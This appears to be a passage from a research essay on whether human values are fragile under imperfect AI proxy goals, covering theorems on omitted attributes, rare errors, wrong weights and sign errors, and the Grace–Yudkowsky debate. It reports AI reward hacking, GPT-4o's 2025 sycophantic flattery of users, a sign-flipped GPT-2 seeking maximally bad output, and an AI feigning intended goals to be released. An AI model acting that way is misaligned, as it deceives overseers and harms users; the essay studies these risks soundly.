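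The effects on people's lives seem to be much smaller than Theorem 1 might suggest. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, the algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made political opinions more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. It had no significant effect on well-being or on hostility between supporters of different parties. These conditions were far from the final state in the theorem, because the experiment was short and the algorithm could only choose and order posts for people who were free to close the app.

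Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because users kept following accounts that the algorithm had led them to. Withdrawing a flawed proxy may therefore not undo its earlier effects.

### How bad the result can get

Theorem 1 doesn't establish whether people end up worse off. Theorem 2 gives a condition under which they can lose any amount of value. The condition is that, if we ignore the floors, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and are worth at least u is *compact* for every level of value u. Loosely, if someone kept changing the world in any one direction, they would eventually run out of resources or bring its value below u.

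If the condition holds, an AI that maximizes any incomplete proxy will eventually bring the value below u, as long as an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. By compactness, one of the states worth at least u has the highest proxy score. From that state, the low floor lets the AI reduce the omitted attribute and spend the freed resources on one the proxy covers. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state worth at least u, so it is worth less than u.

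Theorem 2 also shows that if the condition fails, an AI can maximize at least one incomplete proxy without permanently leaving people below some level of value.

Neth's paper has an example with only two attributes, which could be happiness (x) and beauty (y). The true value is x + y, the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the proxy is happiness alone. The best state has both attributes at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Neth sets the floor at 0, but we can work out the final state for lower floors too:

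| Floor for beauty | Final happiness | Final true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Happiness can never exceed 4.32, however much beauty the AI sacrifices. With a floor of −100, the AI produces 100 fewer units of beauty than in the first row and about 0.07 more units of happiness.

The main reason for such bad exchanges is diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the sets are compact if three things are true. Value and cost must each be a sum of separate contributions from the attributes. Every unit of an attribute must cost at least some minimum amount. And the value that people get from spending a little more on an attribute must shrink towards zero as the attribute grows. (These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The happiness example breaks the one about minimum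 cost and is still compact.)

Without diminishing returns, an omission can be harmless. Suppose the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, the true value is x + 2y and the proxy is y. The AI reduces x to its floor, but each unit of x it gives up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much. Neth uses this case to show that maximizing an incomplete proxy can also maximize the true value. But if the designers had chosen x as the proxy, every exchange would lose value, and a low enough floor would again allow any amount of harm.

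The loss in the recommendation example also has a limit, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the example as a case of Theorem 2. The theorem assumes that lowering an attribute always frees resources. In the example, however, attention use depends on the square of well-being, so pushing well-being below zero would use attention instead of freeing it. The system would therefore stop at zero no matter how low the floors were, and the final value would still be 14.1.

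### Neth's conditions

One of Neth's objections to Theorem 2 is that it guarantees harm only if floors are low enough, and real floors might not be. In the happiness example with a floor of 0, maximizing happiness raises a world's value from 4 to 4.25 if both attributes start at 2, but lowers it from 6 to 4.25 if both start at 3.

The other objection is that the compactness condition excludes any utility function with a lower limit. If nothing can be worth less than 0, the set of states worth at least 0 contains every state the resource constraint allows. That set is unbounded, because an attribute can always take a lower value. Neth finds the exclusion implausible, since proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

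Neth replaces x + y with 1 / (1 + e^−(x + y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The new function ranks states in the same order, so the best state and the state the AI chooses don't change. But the compactness condition no longer holds. On this scale, a floor of −10 would leave people with a value of about 0.003, which is close to the worst possible.

Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every state with the highest true value, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. Theorem 1 then implies that the AI's final state isn't one of the best, so there is some regret. *Actual Balance*, a stronger condition, requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's world. By Theorem 1, maximizing the proxy then leaves people worse off than if nobody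 had switched the AI on.

In Neth's example, a university department tries to maximize the number of papers it publishes. Publishing many more papers may be worth some loss of significance per paper. But if the department floods journals with trivial variations on one paper, its research is worse than before, however many it publishes. Actual Balance holds here if no number of papers could make up for having the least possible significance.

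These conditions account for where the floors actually are, and they require less of the utility function. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on which states are better than others, whereas Compactness depends on the utility values themselves.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, though. Theorem 1 shows that the omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, and Actual Balance adds that any such world is worse than the present one. It is still useful for testing a particular omission, because we can ask whether any world with the least possible amount of the omitted thing could be better than today's. The answer is almost certainly yes for green tea and seems to be no for conscious experience.

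Optimizing a proxy can do harm even if the proxy fails the test. Suppose all four attributes of the recommendation system start at 4, for a total of 16. A state with no diversity and the other three attributes at 5.8 would total 17.3, so Actual Balance doesn't hold for diversity or, for the same reason, for well-being. But optimizing the proxy reduces both to zero, and the total falls to 14.1.

### Avoiding the failure

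Neth considers three ways to avoid proxy failure and finds serious problems with all of them. One is to make the AI's preferences consistent in the way decision theory requires. This doesn't help, because an AI could have perfectly consistent preferences and still kill everyone.

Another option is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under strong assumptions, this can lead to the best possible state. But someone would have to know at every step how much a small change in each attribute matters. Neth objects that people use proxies precisely because they can't measure such things.

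Neth is more sympathetic to what he calls "chill optimization", in which people let the system maximize a proxy, watch whether things are getting better or worse overall, and stop it when things start to get worse. On the path in the recommendation table, they would stop it at a true value of about 20. But the system could take another path where the true value falls from the beginning, and people would then lose a little value before they stopped it.

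This approach needs much less information, because people only have to know whether things are getting better or worse. Even that may be difficult if the damage takes years to appear or if something else, such as a natural disaster, makes things worse at the same time. The AI also has to let people switch it off. Neth thinks this is arguably an easier problem than finding the right proxy for every situation.

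### When an omission is ruinous

Leaving one item off a long list does little damage if the value of the whole is the sum of the items. Suppose there are 100 attributes instead of four, with the same limit of 100 on the sum of their squares. The best state has each attribute at 1, for a total of 100. If the proxy leaves out one attribute, and that attribute can't fall below zero, the other 99 share the freed resources and the total is 99.5. Maximizing this proxy therefore leaves people with half a percent less than they could have had.

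If the attributes multiply, however, the same omission eliminates all the value, because a product with one zero in it is zero. Yudkowsky's example of discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy is closer to this case. On this view, discoveries have no value without consciousness, so more of them don't make up for its absence. Whether a small omission is ruinous therefore depends partly on which human values are worth something on their own, and probably only some are.

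A sum can also lead to ruin if the omitted attribute can fall far enough. How far it falls depends on whether the AI can free resources by harming people or only by neglecting them. Theorem 2 requires that harm frees resources, since the AI must keep gaining something as an attribute falls without limit. Often, though, neglect alone frees nearly all the available resources. A company that stops maintaining a park saves the whole maintenance budget, and poisoning the grass would cost it extra money. In the recommendation example, too, the omitted attributes stop falling at zero. But neglect can still do serious harm when people depend on the resources. Rohin Shah, who publishes the Alignment Newsletter, says in a comment on the model that an AI would take whatever resources were supporting the omitted attribute and use them elsewhere. If those resources were farmland and energy, people could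 starve even though the AI had no reason to hurt them.

An AI that cares even a little about the omitted attribute will not necessarily reduce it to its minimum. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) study an agent that divides limited effort between qualities that an evaluator checks and qualities that nobody checks. The agent responds partly to the evaluation and partly to what people want. They prove that the agent puts no more effort into the unchecked qualities than it should, and usually less, though it may still put in some.

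For example, suppose two qualities matter equally, each equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluator checks only one. If the agent is motivated half by the evaluation and half by the real goal, it puts 80 percent of its effort into the checked quality instead of the ideal 50 percent, and the total is 5 percent below the best possible. If the evaluation accounts for 90 percent of its motivation, the unchecked quality gets 1 percent of the effort and the loss is 23 percent. The loss approaches zero as the agent cares more about the real goal, so a slight misalignment does little harm in this model.

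Wang and Huang are less optimistic about agents that use many tools. Each pair of tools can interact, so the number of things that could go wrong grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities to check and 100 tools create at least 5,050. Developers who add five checks per tool could cover 50 of the 55, but only 500 of the 5,050. Most pairs may hardly matter, but developers would need to know which ones do.

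Today, many things that a goal omits stay above some minimum level because people defend them. A customer who gets no help complains or goes elsewhere, so a firm whose only target is short support calls can't let service get very bad. Laws and public opinion protect many other things that a company's targets omit. These protections last only while the people behind them can resist, and a more capable optimizer might find that removing their ability to resist also frees resources.

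## When the goal has wrong weights or rare errors

A proxy can include everything people value and still be slightly inaccurate. It might overrate a few outcomes, or give one value a little too much weight. How much harm this does depends on the sense in which the error is small, because an error that is tiny by one measure can be as large as possible by another.

### An error that is small everywhere

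Suppose the proxy is never off by more than some amount e, whatever the outcome. Then an AI that maximizes the proxy loses at most 2e. The proof takes one line, where x\* is again the best outcome by the intended goal and x̂ is the best by the proxy:

U(x̂) ≥ Û(x̂) − e ≥ Û(x\*) − e ≥ U(x\*) − 2e

The first step holds because the proxy overrates x̂ by at most e, the second because nothing scores higher than x̂ on the proxy, and the third because the proxy underrates x\* by at most e.

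In the call centre, a brisk call is worth 10 and a chatty call is worth 8. If scores can be off by 1, both might score 9, so the operator might pick the chatty call and lose 2. Hanging up is worth 0, so it can't score more than 1 and the operator will never choose it.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of options or how hard the AI optimizes. If e is 1 percent of the distance between the worst possible world and the best, an AI of unlimited power would still get at least 98 percent of the way to the best one. So the value fragility thesis is false for errors of this sort, at least if it means people lose most of what they value.

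The AI's favourite world might still look nothing like the intended one. Suppose people value apples at 0.51 each and pears at 0.49, both cost the same, and the AI has the two weights swapped. It will spend the whole budget on pears when people would have bought only apples, but the pears are worth 96 percent as much to people as the apples would have been.

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a more general bound. In a slightly simplified form, it is:

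regret ≤ (how far the proxy underrates the best option) + (the most it overrates any option)

Underrating options is mostly harmless. If a proxy wrongly gives zero to all but the best of a million options, almost all its scores are wrong, but the AI still picks the best option and the regret is 0. However, a single overrated option can be enough to ruin the result. If a proxy is exactly right about 999,999 options but gives its top score to the worst one, the AI picks the worst option.

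### Rare errors and the average

The average error of that last proxy is at most a millionth of the scale, so it is excellent by the usual measure. The call centre's reward model, which overrated one recording in 10,000, failed for the same reason.

The average is a fair guide when the AI searches very little. Suppose it looks at 100 outcomes at random and takes the one with the highest score. It will find the bad, overrated outcome about once in 10,000 searches. If it looks at a million outcomes, it has a 63 percent chance of finding that outcome, and if it looks at ten million, it is almost certain to find it.

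*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) uses a measure that covers the range between the average error and the largest one. This is a *tilted average* of the squared error, which gives extra weight to large errors according to a parameter t:

(1/t) × ln(average of exp(t × error²))

When t is close to 0, this is nearly the ordinary average. As t grows, it rises towards the square of the largest error. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and a proxy is off by 1 on one outcome in a million. Its error by this measure is 0.000002 when t is 1, 0.002 when t is 10, 0.31 when t is 20 and 0.86 when t is 100.

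### Disastrous proxies that pass a test

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines how strict a test would have to be to exclude every disastrous goal. In the paper's model, researchers train an agent until its goal is close enough to the human one, then let it optimize the world.

They define an *optimizer* as any rule that takes a goal, a starting probability for each possible state of the world and a level of power k, and returns new probabilities. When k is 0, the rule changes nothing. As k increases, the expected score on the goal never falls. As k grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states with scores arbitrarily close to the maximum, and the expected score approaches that maximum.

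A proxy is *η-catastrophic* if the expected true value ends up at η or below as k grows without limit, for every optimizer and every starting set of probabilities. It is *catastrophic* if η is the lowest true value of any state. The definition is strict, since a proxy doesn't qualify if even one optimizer avoids the bad result. But it doesn't require the worst state to be terrible. If the worst possible outcome is a late train, a proxy that always makes the train late counts as catastrophic.

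The simplest version has a finite list of states with scores from 0 to 1. A proxy passes the test if it is wrong about no more than some fraction of them. If no state scores exactly 1 and the states aren't all equally good, a catastrophic proxy can pass whenever the test allows even one wrong state (Theorem 4.1). The proxy used in the proof gives the worst state a score of 1 and is otherwise correct.

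In their example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction where two trains are arriving:

| What the trains do | Intended goal | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The test would exclude this proxy only if it allowed errors on fewer than a quarter of the states, which here means no errors. Twenty switches have more than a million settings, so a test that allows one error in a million could still let a similar proxy through.

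The theorem concerns unlimited power, but we can also work out what happens at finite power. Suppose a crash initially has a probability of one in a million and the other three settings are equally likely. The *Boltzmann optimizer*, one of Cross and colleagues' examples, reweights the states by exp(k × proxy score). Training with the usual KL penalty does the same, with 1/λ in place of k.

| Power k | Chance of a crash | Expected true value |
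|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.000007 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.0004 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| 150 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 0.999 | 0.0006 |

The agent gets steadily better at running the junction up to a power of about 50, and the error is barely visible in its results. But at a power of about 150, it usually crashes the trains.

Rare errors are less dangerous if people regard some states as perfect. The proxy can't score anything above 1, so an overrated disaster can only tie with the perfect states, and some optimizers would choose a perfect one. Theorem 4.2 shows that, for goals with at least three different scores, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about more states than there are perfect ones. If 100,000 states out of a million are perfect, that takes at least 100,001 errors. A proxy whose scores could go above 1 wouldn't have this protection. Even with the limit, a proxy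 with fewer errors can still lead to disaster if the agent chooses the disaster in a tie.

### The spike

Theorem 5.1 concerns a world whose state varies continuously, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Each goal is a continuous function of the state that equals 0 somewhere and 1 somewhere else. The test samples states at random, and a proxy passes if the chance that it differs from the intended goal by more than α is less than β. The theorem is that for every intended goal and any α and β between 0 and 1, at least one catastrophic proxy passes.

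The proof builds the proxy out of the intended goal. Suppose the state is a number x between 0 and 1 and its true value is also x, so the worst state is 0. Let the tolerance be 0.1 and the permitted error rate one in a thousand. Cross and colleagues' method goes like this:

1. Raise all scores below 0.05 to 0.05 and lower all scores above 0.95 to 0.95. No score changes by more than 0.05.
2. Add a spike at x = 0, where the score is 1. It drops back to 0.05 by x = 0.0003.
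3. Add a downward spike somewhere else, say at x = 0.5, where the score falls to 0. This one is there only because every goal in the model has to reach 0.

The proxy can be off by more than 0.1 only inside the spikes, which occupy 0.0009 of the line, so it passes the test. But x = 0 is now the only state with a score of 1, and a strong enough optimizer will move nearly all the probability very close to it, where the true value is close to 0. A stricter test would reject this proxy but not a similar one with thinner spikes.

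One could object that no sensible goal has spikes like these. In one dimension, limiting how steeply the error can change would solve the problem. If the error changes by at most 10 per unit of distance, an error of 1 at x = 0 means an error of at least 0.5 everywhere up to x = 0.05. A test would find errors that large in about 5 percent of states.

This doesn't help much in a complicated world. In a ten-dimensional box with sides of length 1, the region within 0.05 of a corner along every axis makes up about a ten-trillionth of the volume, and a realistic description of the world has far more than ten dimensions. So random sampling may almost never find an error, even one that is gradual and covers a wide range of every variable.

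Cross and colleagues prove in these theorems that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. They call the proxy in the proof of Theorem 5.1 "not particularly natural" and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Calculating the probability of a catastrophe would require specifying how likely training is to produce each possible goal, which their model doesn't include.

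### Whether training would produce such errors

*Formalizing the fragility of values*, a research proposal from Dovetail Research, where Cross works, offers the guess that a "non-trivial fraction" of the approximate goals that would actually end up in AI systems would be catastrophic under plausible optimization, and that another non-trivial fraction would turn out well. How often such goals would be catastrophic is the right question, but nobody has yet calculated an answer.

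Buckman and colleagues give a reason for pessimism about agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded experience and then choose the policy with the highest estimated value. In most real tasks, they argue, bad policies vastly outnumber good ones, and the data contain little information about most of them. An agent that takes its estimates at face value will badly overrate some policies and probably pick a bad one. For example, if errors fall at random and one policy in a hundred is good, the most overrated policy has a 99 percent chance of being bad. They add that researchers have widely observed overestimation on standard benchmarks, typically together with poor performance. The argument is weaker for agents that collect fresh data during training.

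*Mind the spikes* (2023) studies learned functions that fit every training example exactly, including the ones with wrong labels. Such a function can combine a smooth part that predicts well with a narrow spike at each mislabeled example, and the spikes don't harm its average accuracy. In a reward model, a terrible reply that a rater approved by accident could become one of these spikes. Random rater mistakes that do little harm to average accuracy might then greatly affect an agent that searches for the highest reward. But the functions in the paper were deliberately designed to have spikes, so they aren't evidence of how often ordinary training produces them.

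The main reason for optimism is that neural networks seem to prefer simple functions, and an isolated exception makes a function more complicated. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested this preference on a very small problem, using rules that assign a yes or no to each of 128 possible inputs. They trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ rules fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picked one of these at random would do no better than chance on the rest. The networks did far better than chance when the correct rule was simple. They did significantly worse on simple rules when the researchers changed their initial settings in a way that weakened the preference for simplicity.

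A preference for simplicity may not give much protection against a spike. Picking out one state from a million takes about 20 bits. If each extra bit of complexity halves the probability of learning a function, a goal with an exception at one particular state is at least a million times less likely than the same goal without it. But the exception could be at any of the million states, so the chance of having one somewhere might be substantial unless the training data rule it out. Mingard and colleagues found a similar balance in their networks, where the preference for simplicity roughly cancelled the growth in the number of functions as complexity increased.

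A preference for simplicity also helps only if the right answer is simple. For very complicated targets, both versions of the network did poorly, and the version with the stronger preference typically learned a rule simpler than the correct one. If human values are complicated, training might avoid strange isolated exceptions but leave out real subtleties. For instance, an AI might learn the very simple rule that longer answers are always better.

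Cross and colleagues considered using a simplicity bias to calculate the probability of catastrophe, but the assumption doesn't determine an answer. As *The probability of an event under a simplicity prior* explains, the length of a function's shortest program depends on the programming language. In one possible language, every program outputs the same catastrophic goal unless it begins with ten zeros, in which case the computer runs the rest of it normally. People could still write any program they liked in this language, but a random program would produce the catastrophic goal at least 1,023 times out of 1,024. If the default goal were harmless instead, catastrophe would be very unlikely.

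No real network resembles this language, so the result mostly means that researchers would have to measure the biases of actual training methods. A reader of the post thought it unsafe to assume simplicity, because developers train on enormous amounts of data and what a model learns may well be about as complicated as that data.

### Wrong weights

An AI might make no bizarre mistakes about particular outcomes but still care about things in the wrong proportions. A model from SatisfIA, a research project on AI systems that don't maximize, makes it possible to calculate the loss. An agent does the shopping for a household with a fixed budget. If f₁, f₂ and so on are the fractions of the budget it spends on each good, the household's value is

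U = w₁ ln f₁ + w₂ ln f₂ + …

The weights w₁, w₂ and so on measure how much each good matters and add up to 1. The logarithms mean that the first bit of spending on a good is worth more than the last. The best plan is to spend in proportion to the weights, so that a good with a weight of 0.3 gets 30 percent of the budget. An agent with estimated weights ŵ₁, ŵ₂ and so on will spend in proportion to those instead. Subtracting one result from the other gives

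regret = w₁ ln(w₁/ŵ₁) + w₂ ln(w₂/ŵ₂) + …

This is the KL divergence between the true weights and the estimated ones. (If the true weights add up to some other total, the regret is that total times the divergence.) In this model a regret also has a concrete meaning, because it is equivalent to reducing the whole budget by a certain percentage and spending the rest perfectly. Suppose there are two goods that matter equally:

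| Estimated weights | Regret | Equivalent budget cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 / 0.49 | 0.0002 | 0.02% |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.51 | 40% |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 1.6 | 80% |
| 1 / 0 | infinite | 100% |

Small errors in the weights do very little harm here. Regret grows roughly with the square of the error, so halving a small error removes about three quarters of the regret. The 2e bound doesn't imply this, because the gap between the two goals' scores grows without limit as a household's spending on one good approaches zero. A proxy can therefore be safe to maximize even if it is very inaccurate for outcomes that rank near the bottom under both goals.

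The infinite loss in the last row comes from ignoring a good completely. Suppose the true weights are 0.99 and 0.01. An agent that gives the minor good a weight of 0.0001, a hundred times too little, does as much harm as a budget cut of 3.6 percent. An agent that gives it no weight at all does infinite harm, although its weights are off by only 0.01. Even a little concern for everything people need is worth a great deal in this model, which fits what happened with omitted attributes in the model by Wang and Huang. (The logarithm exaggerates this, since most goods aren't things a household would give up everything else to get.)

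The SatisfIA researchers also simulated random errors in the weights. They generated many sets of true and estimated weights, ranked the same 1,000 random budgets by each, and checked whether the budgets that the estimates ranked higher were really better. When a typical estimate was off by a factor of about 2.7, higher-ranked budgets were better on average all the way to the top. When it was off by a factor of about 20, the true value rose until roughly the 950th budget and then fell sharply, so an agent would do better to choose the budget at the 95th percentile than the one it thought best. The decline was larger when there were fewer goods.

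Even with poor estimates, harder optimization helped on average, and an error of a few percent would hardly matter. For many goods and small independent errors, the average regret is about half the variance of the logarithm of the error. If each weight is typically off by 10 percent, the average regret is about 0.005, or half a percent of the budget.

Results were much worse in another of their simulations, where the agent had to learn the shape of the goal from very few examples. A person ranked 20 random states of a world with five variables, making occasional mistakes, and the agent fitted a function with about 1,000 adjustable coefficients to the ranking. It then chose the state that the function scored highest out of 1,000 new ones. In about a quarter of 100 runs, its choice was among the 200 worst. A random choice would be among them a fifth of the time, so the difference may be due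 to chance. Maximizing the function was therefore risky, even though the agent had learned something useful. Its choice was also among the 100 best about a quarter of the time, compared with a tenth for a random choice.

### All the right values in the wrong proportions

Cross and colleagues also have a theorem about weights, which looks less reassuring. Theorem 6.1 assumes that people and the agent value the same several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. They may differ only in how much of one attribute they would give up for another.

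Such an agent always ends up on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states where nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another, but it might end up anywhere on it. By the theorem, if the attributes have limited ranges, an η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists exactly when some state on the frontier has a true value of η or less. Cross and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. For some such agents, the best plan is to serve as many awful meals as possible.

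This doesn't contradict the household model, because Theorem 6.1 assumes only that an AI cares about the right things and puts no limit on how wrong its weights can be. The size of the error matters in the recommendation system with four attributes, where the highest possible total is 20. If the proxy gives revenue 20 percent too much weight, the total is still 19.9. If it gives revenue ten times too much weight, the total falls to 12.8. The worst state on the frontier, with all the attention on one attribute, has a total of 10, so no error in the proportions can make the total lower.

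An agent like this could produce the worst feasible state only if every other feasible state were worse in at least one respect. Cross and colleagues think this is possible but not very natural. Usually some state is worse in every way, and an agent that values all the attributes will avoid it.

Something like a wrong weight affected ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the models' behaviour. For an update to GPT-4o, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

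Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it, although some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. The error was serious enough to raise concerns about users' mental health, but the model remained useful in most ways, and OpenAI could see what was wrong and reverse it. The outcome was closer to the middle rows of the household table than to a catastrophe.

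### Sign errors

*Formalizing the fragility of values* describes a missing minus sign in an AI's goal as essentially a one-bit change that leads to the worst possible result, because the AI then minimizes what people wanted it to maximize. The same proposal also says that small changes usually have small effects, as they do in the household model.

A sign error is small only in the sense that it takes few words to describe. If values run from −1 to 1, flipping the sign makes the proxy wrong by 2 at both ends of the scale, the largest error possible. The average error will usually also be large, so almost any test would reveal the mistake. A sign error is dangerous mainly if it is introduced after testing or if nobody is monitoring the system.

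OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes an accident that happened while researchers were training a language model to continue text in ways that people rated highly. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model went on writing natural language while seeking low ratings. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, a result the researchers described as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep at the time and noticed the problem only when training had finished.

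This mistake did no lasting harm, and the researchers suggested letting any rater halt the training in future. But it showed that when a goal is reversed, everything else that developers get right can help the model pursue the wrong goal. The model found the text that raters most disliked because their judgments were sound and it learned from them effectively.

### Near misses

Brian Tomasik, on the website Reducing Suffering, argues that for this reason an AI whose goal is nearly right might be worse than one whose goal is completely wrong. He calls such cases *near misses*. An AI that only wants paperclips would kill everyone but have no particular reason to create beings that can suffer, while an AI that almost shares human values might create a great many of them.

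One of Tomasik's examples is an AI that perfectly represents what people value but minimizes it because of a sign error. Another, which seems a little less far-fetched, is an AI that fills the universe with minds it considers happy. Its idea of happiness is slightly wrong, so these minds suffer from something like severe depression. Because this AI isn't aiming for suffering, each part of its universe would contain much less suffering than in the first example, but the total could still be enormous.

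Ordinary communication can fail in the same way. In 2016, an aide on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign asked its IT staff about a suspicious email that told the campaign chairman to change his password. A staff member meant to call the email illegitimate but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into the account, whereas a reply of random letters would have done no harm.

If near misses are worse than wide ones, progress in alignment could at first increase the danger. Tomasik describes the risk of a near miss as close to zero if nobody tries to give the AI human values, rising to a peak when attempts partly succeed, and falling to zero if they succeed perfectly. Whether more research reduces the risk depends on which side of the peak we are on, and Tomasik doesn't claim to know.

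The argument is strongest for people who mainly want to prevent suffering. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain. Getting an AI to care about suffering can then prevent at most that millionth. If there is more than a one-in-a-million chance that the AI's goal will be reversed, the expected harm is greater than the expected benefit. This doesn't hold for happiness if there would be little of it by default, because a correct goal could add a great deal and a reversed one couldn't take much away.

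Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic and has no firm view on whether near misses are worse overall. An AI that nearly shares human values might know to avoid causing the most extreme agony. A paperclip maximizer wouldn't avoid causing it, and might run simulations of suffering creatures if doing so helped it make paperclips. An AI with a distorted idea of consciousness might also create fewer conscious beings than a perfectly aligned one would. These objections seem strong enough that the risk of a near miss isn't a reason to prefer a badly wrong goal, but the objections don't apply to a clean sign error.

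Developers might be able to prevent the worst near misses without making the goal more accurate. *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, Arbital, 2017) recommends keeping an AI's design far from any design that would lead to a fate worse than death. An AI that maximizes a full description of human values doesn't meet this standard, because flipping a single sign would make it minimize those values.

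Yudkowsky considers adding a decoy to the goal. The AI would regard some harmless object, such as a piece of paper with a certain code written on it, as the worst thing that could exist. If its goal were reversed, it would fill the universe with copies of that paper instead of torturing anyone. But Yudkowsky thinks this would fail, since the AI would realize that nobody would make the paper if not for the decoy, and would remove the decoy from the goals of its successors. A better decoy might be something that would occasionally happen anyway.

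Yudkowsky's preferred solution is to leave out the information that a reversed goal would need. People could train an AI on examples in which death and everything worse than death have the same label, "bad". The AI would learn to avoid all of them but couldn't work out which was worst. A commenter pointed out that if the AI ever had to choose between people's deaths and something worse, it would treat them as equally bad. Another commenter doubted that anyone could teach an AI what people want without also teaching it what they most want to avoid, because learning how much someone values being free of pain means comparing that with being in pain.

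## Whether a flawed goal would lead to catastrophe

In most models where a small error leads to catastrophe, the AI optimizes as hard as it can and nobody interferes. The argument's fourth premise is that both conditions will hold in the real world, because a capable AI will optimize strongly and people won't correct it in time. Much of the dispute about whether human values are fragile is actually about this premise.

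### Faces without noses

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, thinks that Yudkowsky's examples involve the wrong kind of error. A mind without boredom, or without any concern for consciousness, is missing a value entirely. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace compares calling human values fragile on this basis to calling human faces fragile because a face without a nose doesn't look human. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, and someone listing human values from memory might leave out boredom, but a neural network trained on many photographs hardly ever leaves out a nose. Grace saw almost no malformed faces (one was made of neon green goo) on a website of computer-generated portraits.

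She also doesn't know how to describe a small error that training could plausibly leave and that would cause a disaster. An AI might have a slightly different concept of justice, or care a little too much about satisfaction compared with joy, but it isn't obvious why either would ruin the future. In the household model, small errors in the weights do almost no harm, which supports her view.

However, a face generator produces typical faces rather than searching all possible images for the one that scores highest as a face. When Gao and colleagues searched for high-scoring replies, the true quality of the replies eventually fell. Grace's comparison is therefore good evidence about an AI that acts roughly as a decent person typically would, but weaker evidence about one that looks for the best conceivable outcome.

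Grace accepts that a learned goal could also be far from the intended one. A system that understands its situation might pretend to have the intended goal so that people release it, and its real goal could then be almost anything. If developers can avoid creating such a system, she expects the learned goal to be very close to the intended one and to get closer with more data.

### Coexistence and correction

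People with different values mostly manage to live together. Grace pictures human values as a region instead of a single point. Even one person might reach different conclusions after reflecting on two different occasions. Grace argues that a future decided by an AI with values inside this region would be no worse, on average, than one decided by other people. Around it is a larger region that includes agents with bad values who behave acceptably because it is in their interest, though Grace thinks this region probably shrinks for very capable AIs. Nobody knows how close an AI's values must be to human values to avoid catastrophe, so showing that training is imperfect isn't enough to show that catastrophe would follow.

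One reply is that people get along because none of them has much power. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* quotes a comparison between classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want only to prevent suffering. The two groups think in similar ways and read the same blogs. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would leave it empty.

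In an earlier post, Grace argued that a great deal depends on whether an AI takes over suddenly. If it doesn't, the outcome depends on how fast people can correct its errors compared with how fast its influence grows. Suppose AI systems make 10 percent of important decisions when somebody notices a flaw, and the flaw takes three months to fix. By then, the systems' share of decisions will have grown to 12 percent if it doubles every year, or 28 percent if it doubles every two months. Grace points out that companies and political processes already pursue goals that differ from what most people want, while laws and social pressure keep them from going too far wrong. It isn't obvious to her that imperfect AI would be worse.

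Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that existing work answers Grace's objections or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. They think current alignment techniques are probably not good enough to prevent a catastrophe.

### The hidden maximizer

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who reviewed the debate that Grace's earlier post started, thought the participants were talking past each other. Turner considered "value is fragile" an incomplete claim, because fragility is how much the value of the final outcome changes when the goals of powerful actors change slightly, and that depends on how everything else in the world works.

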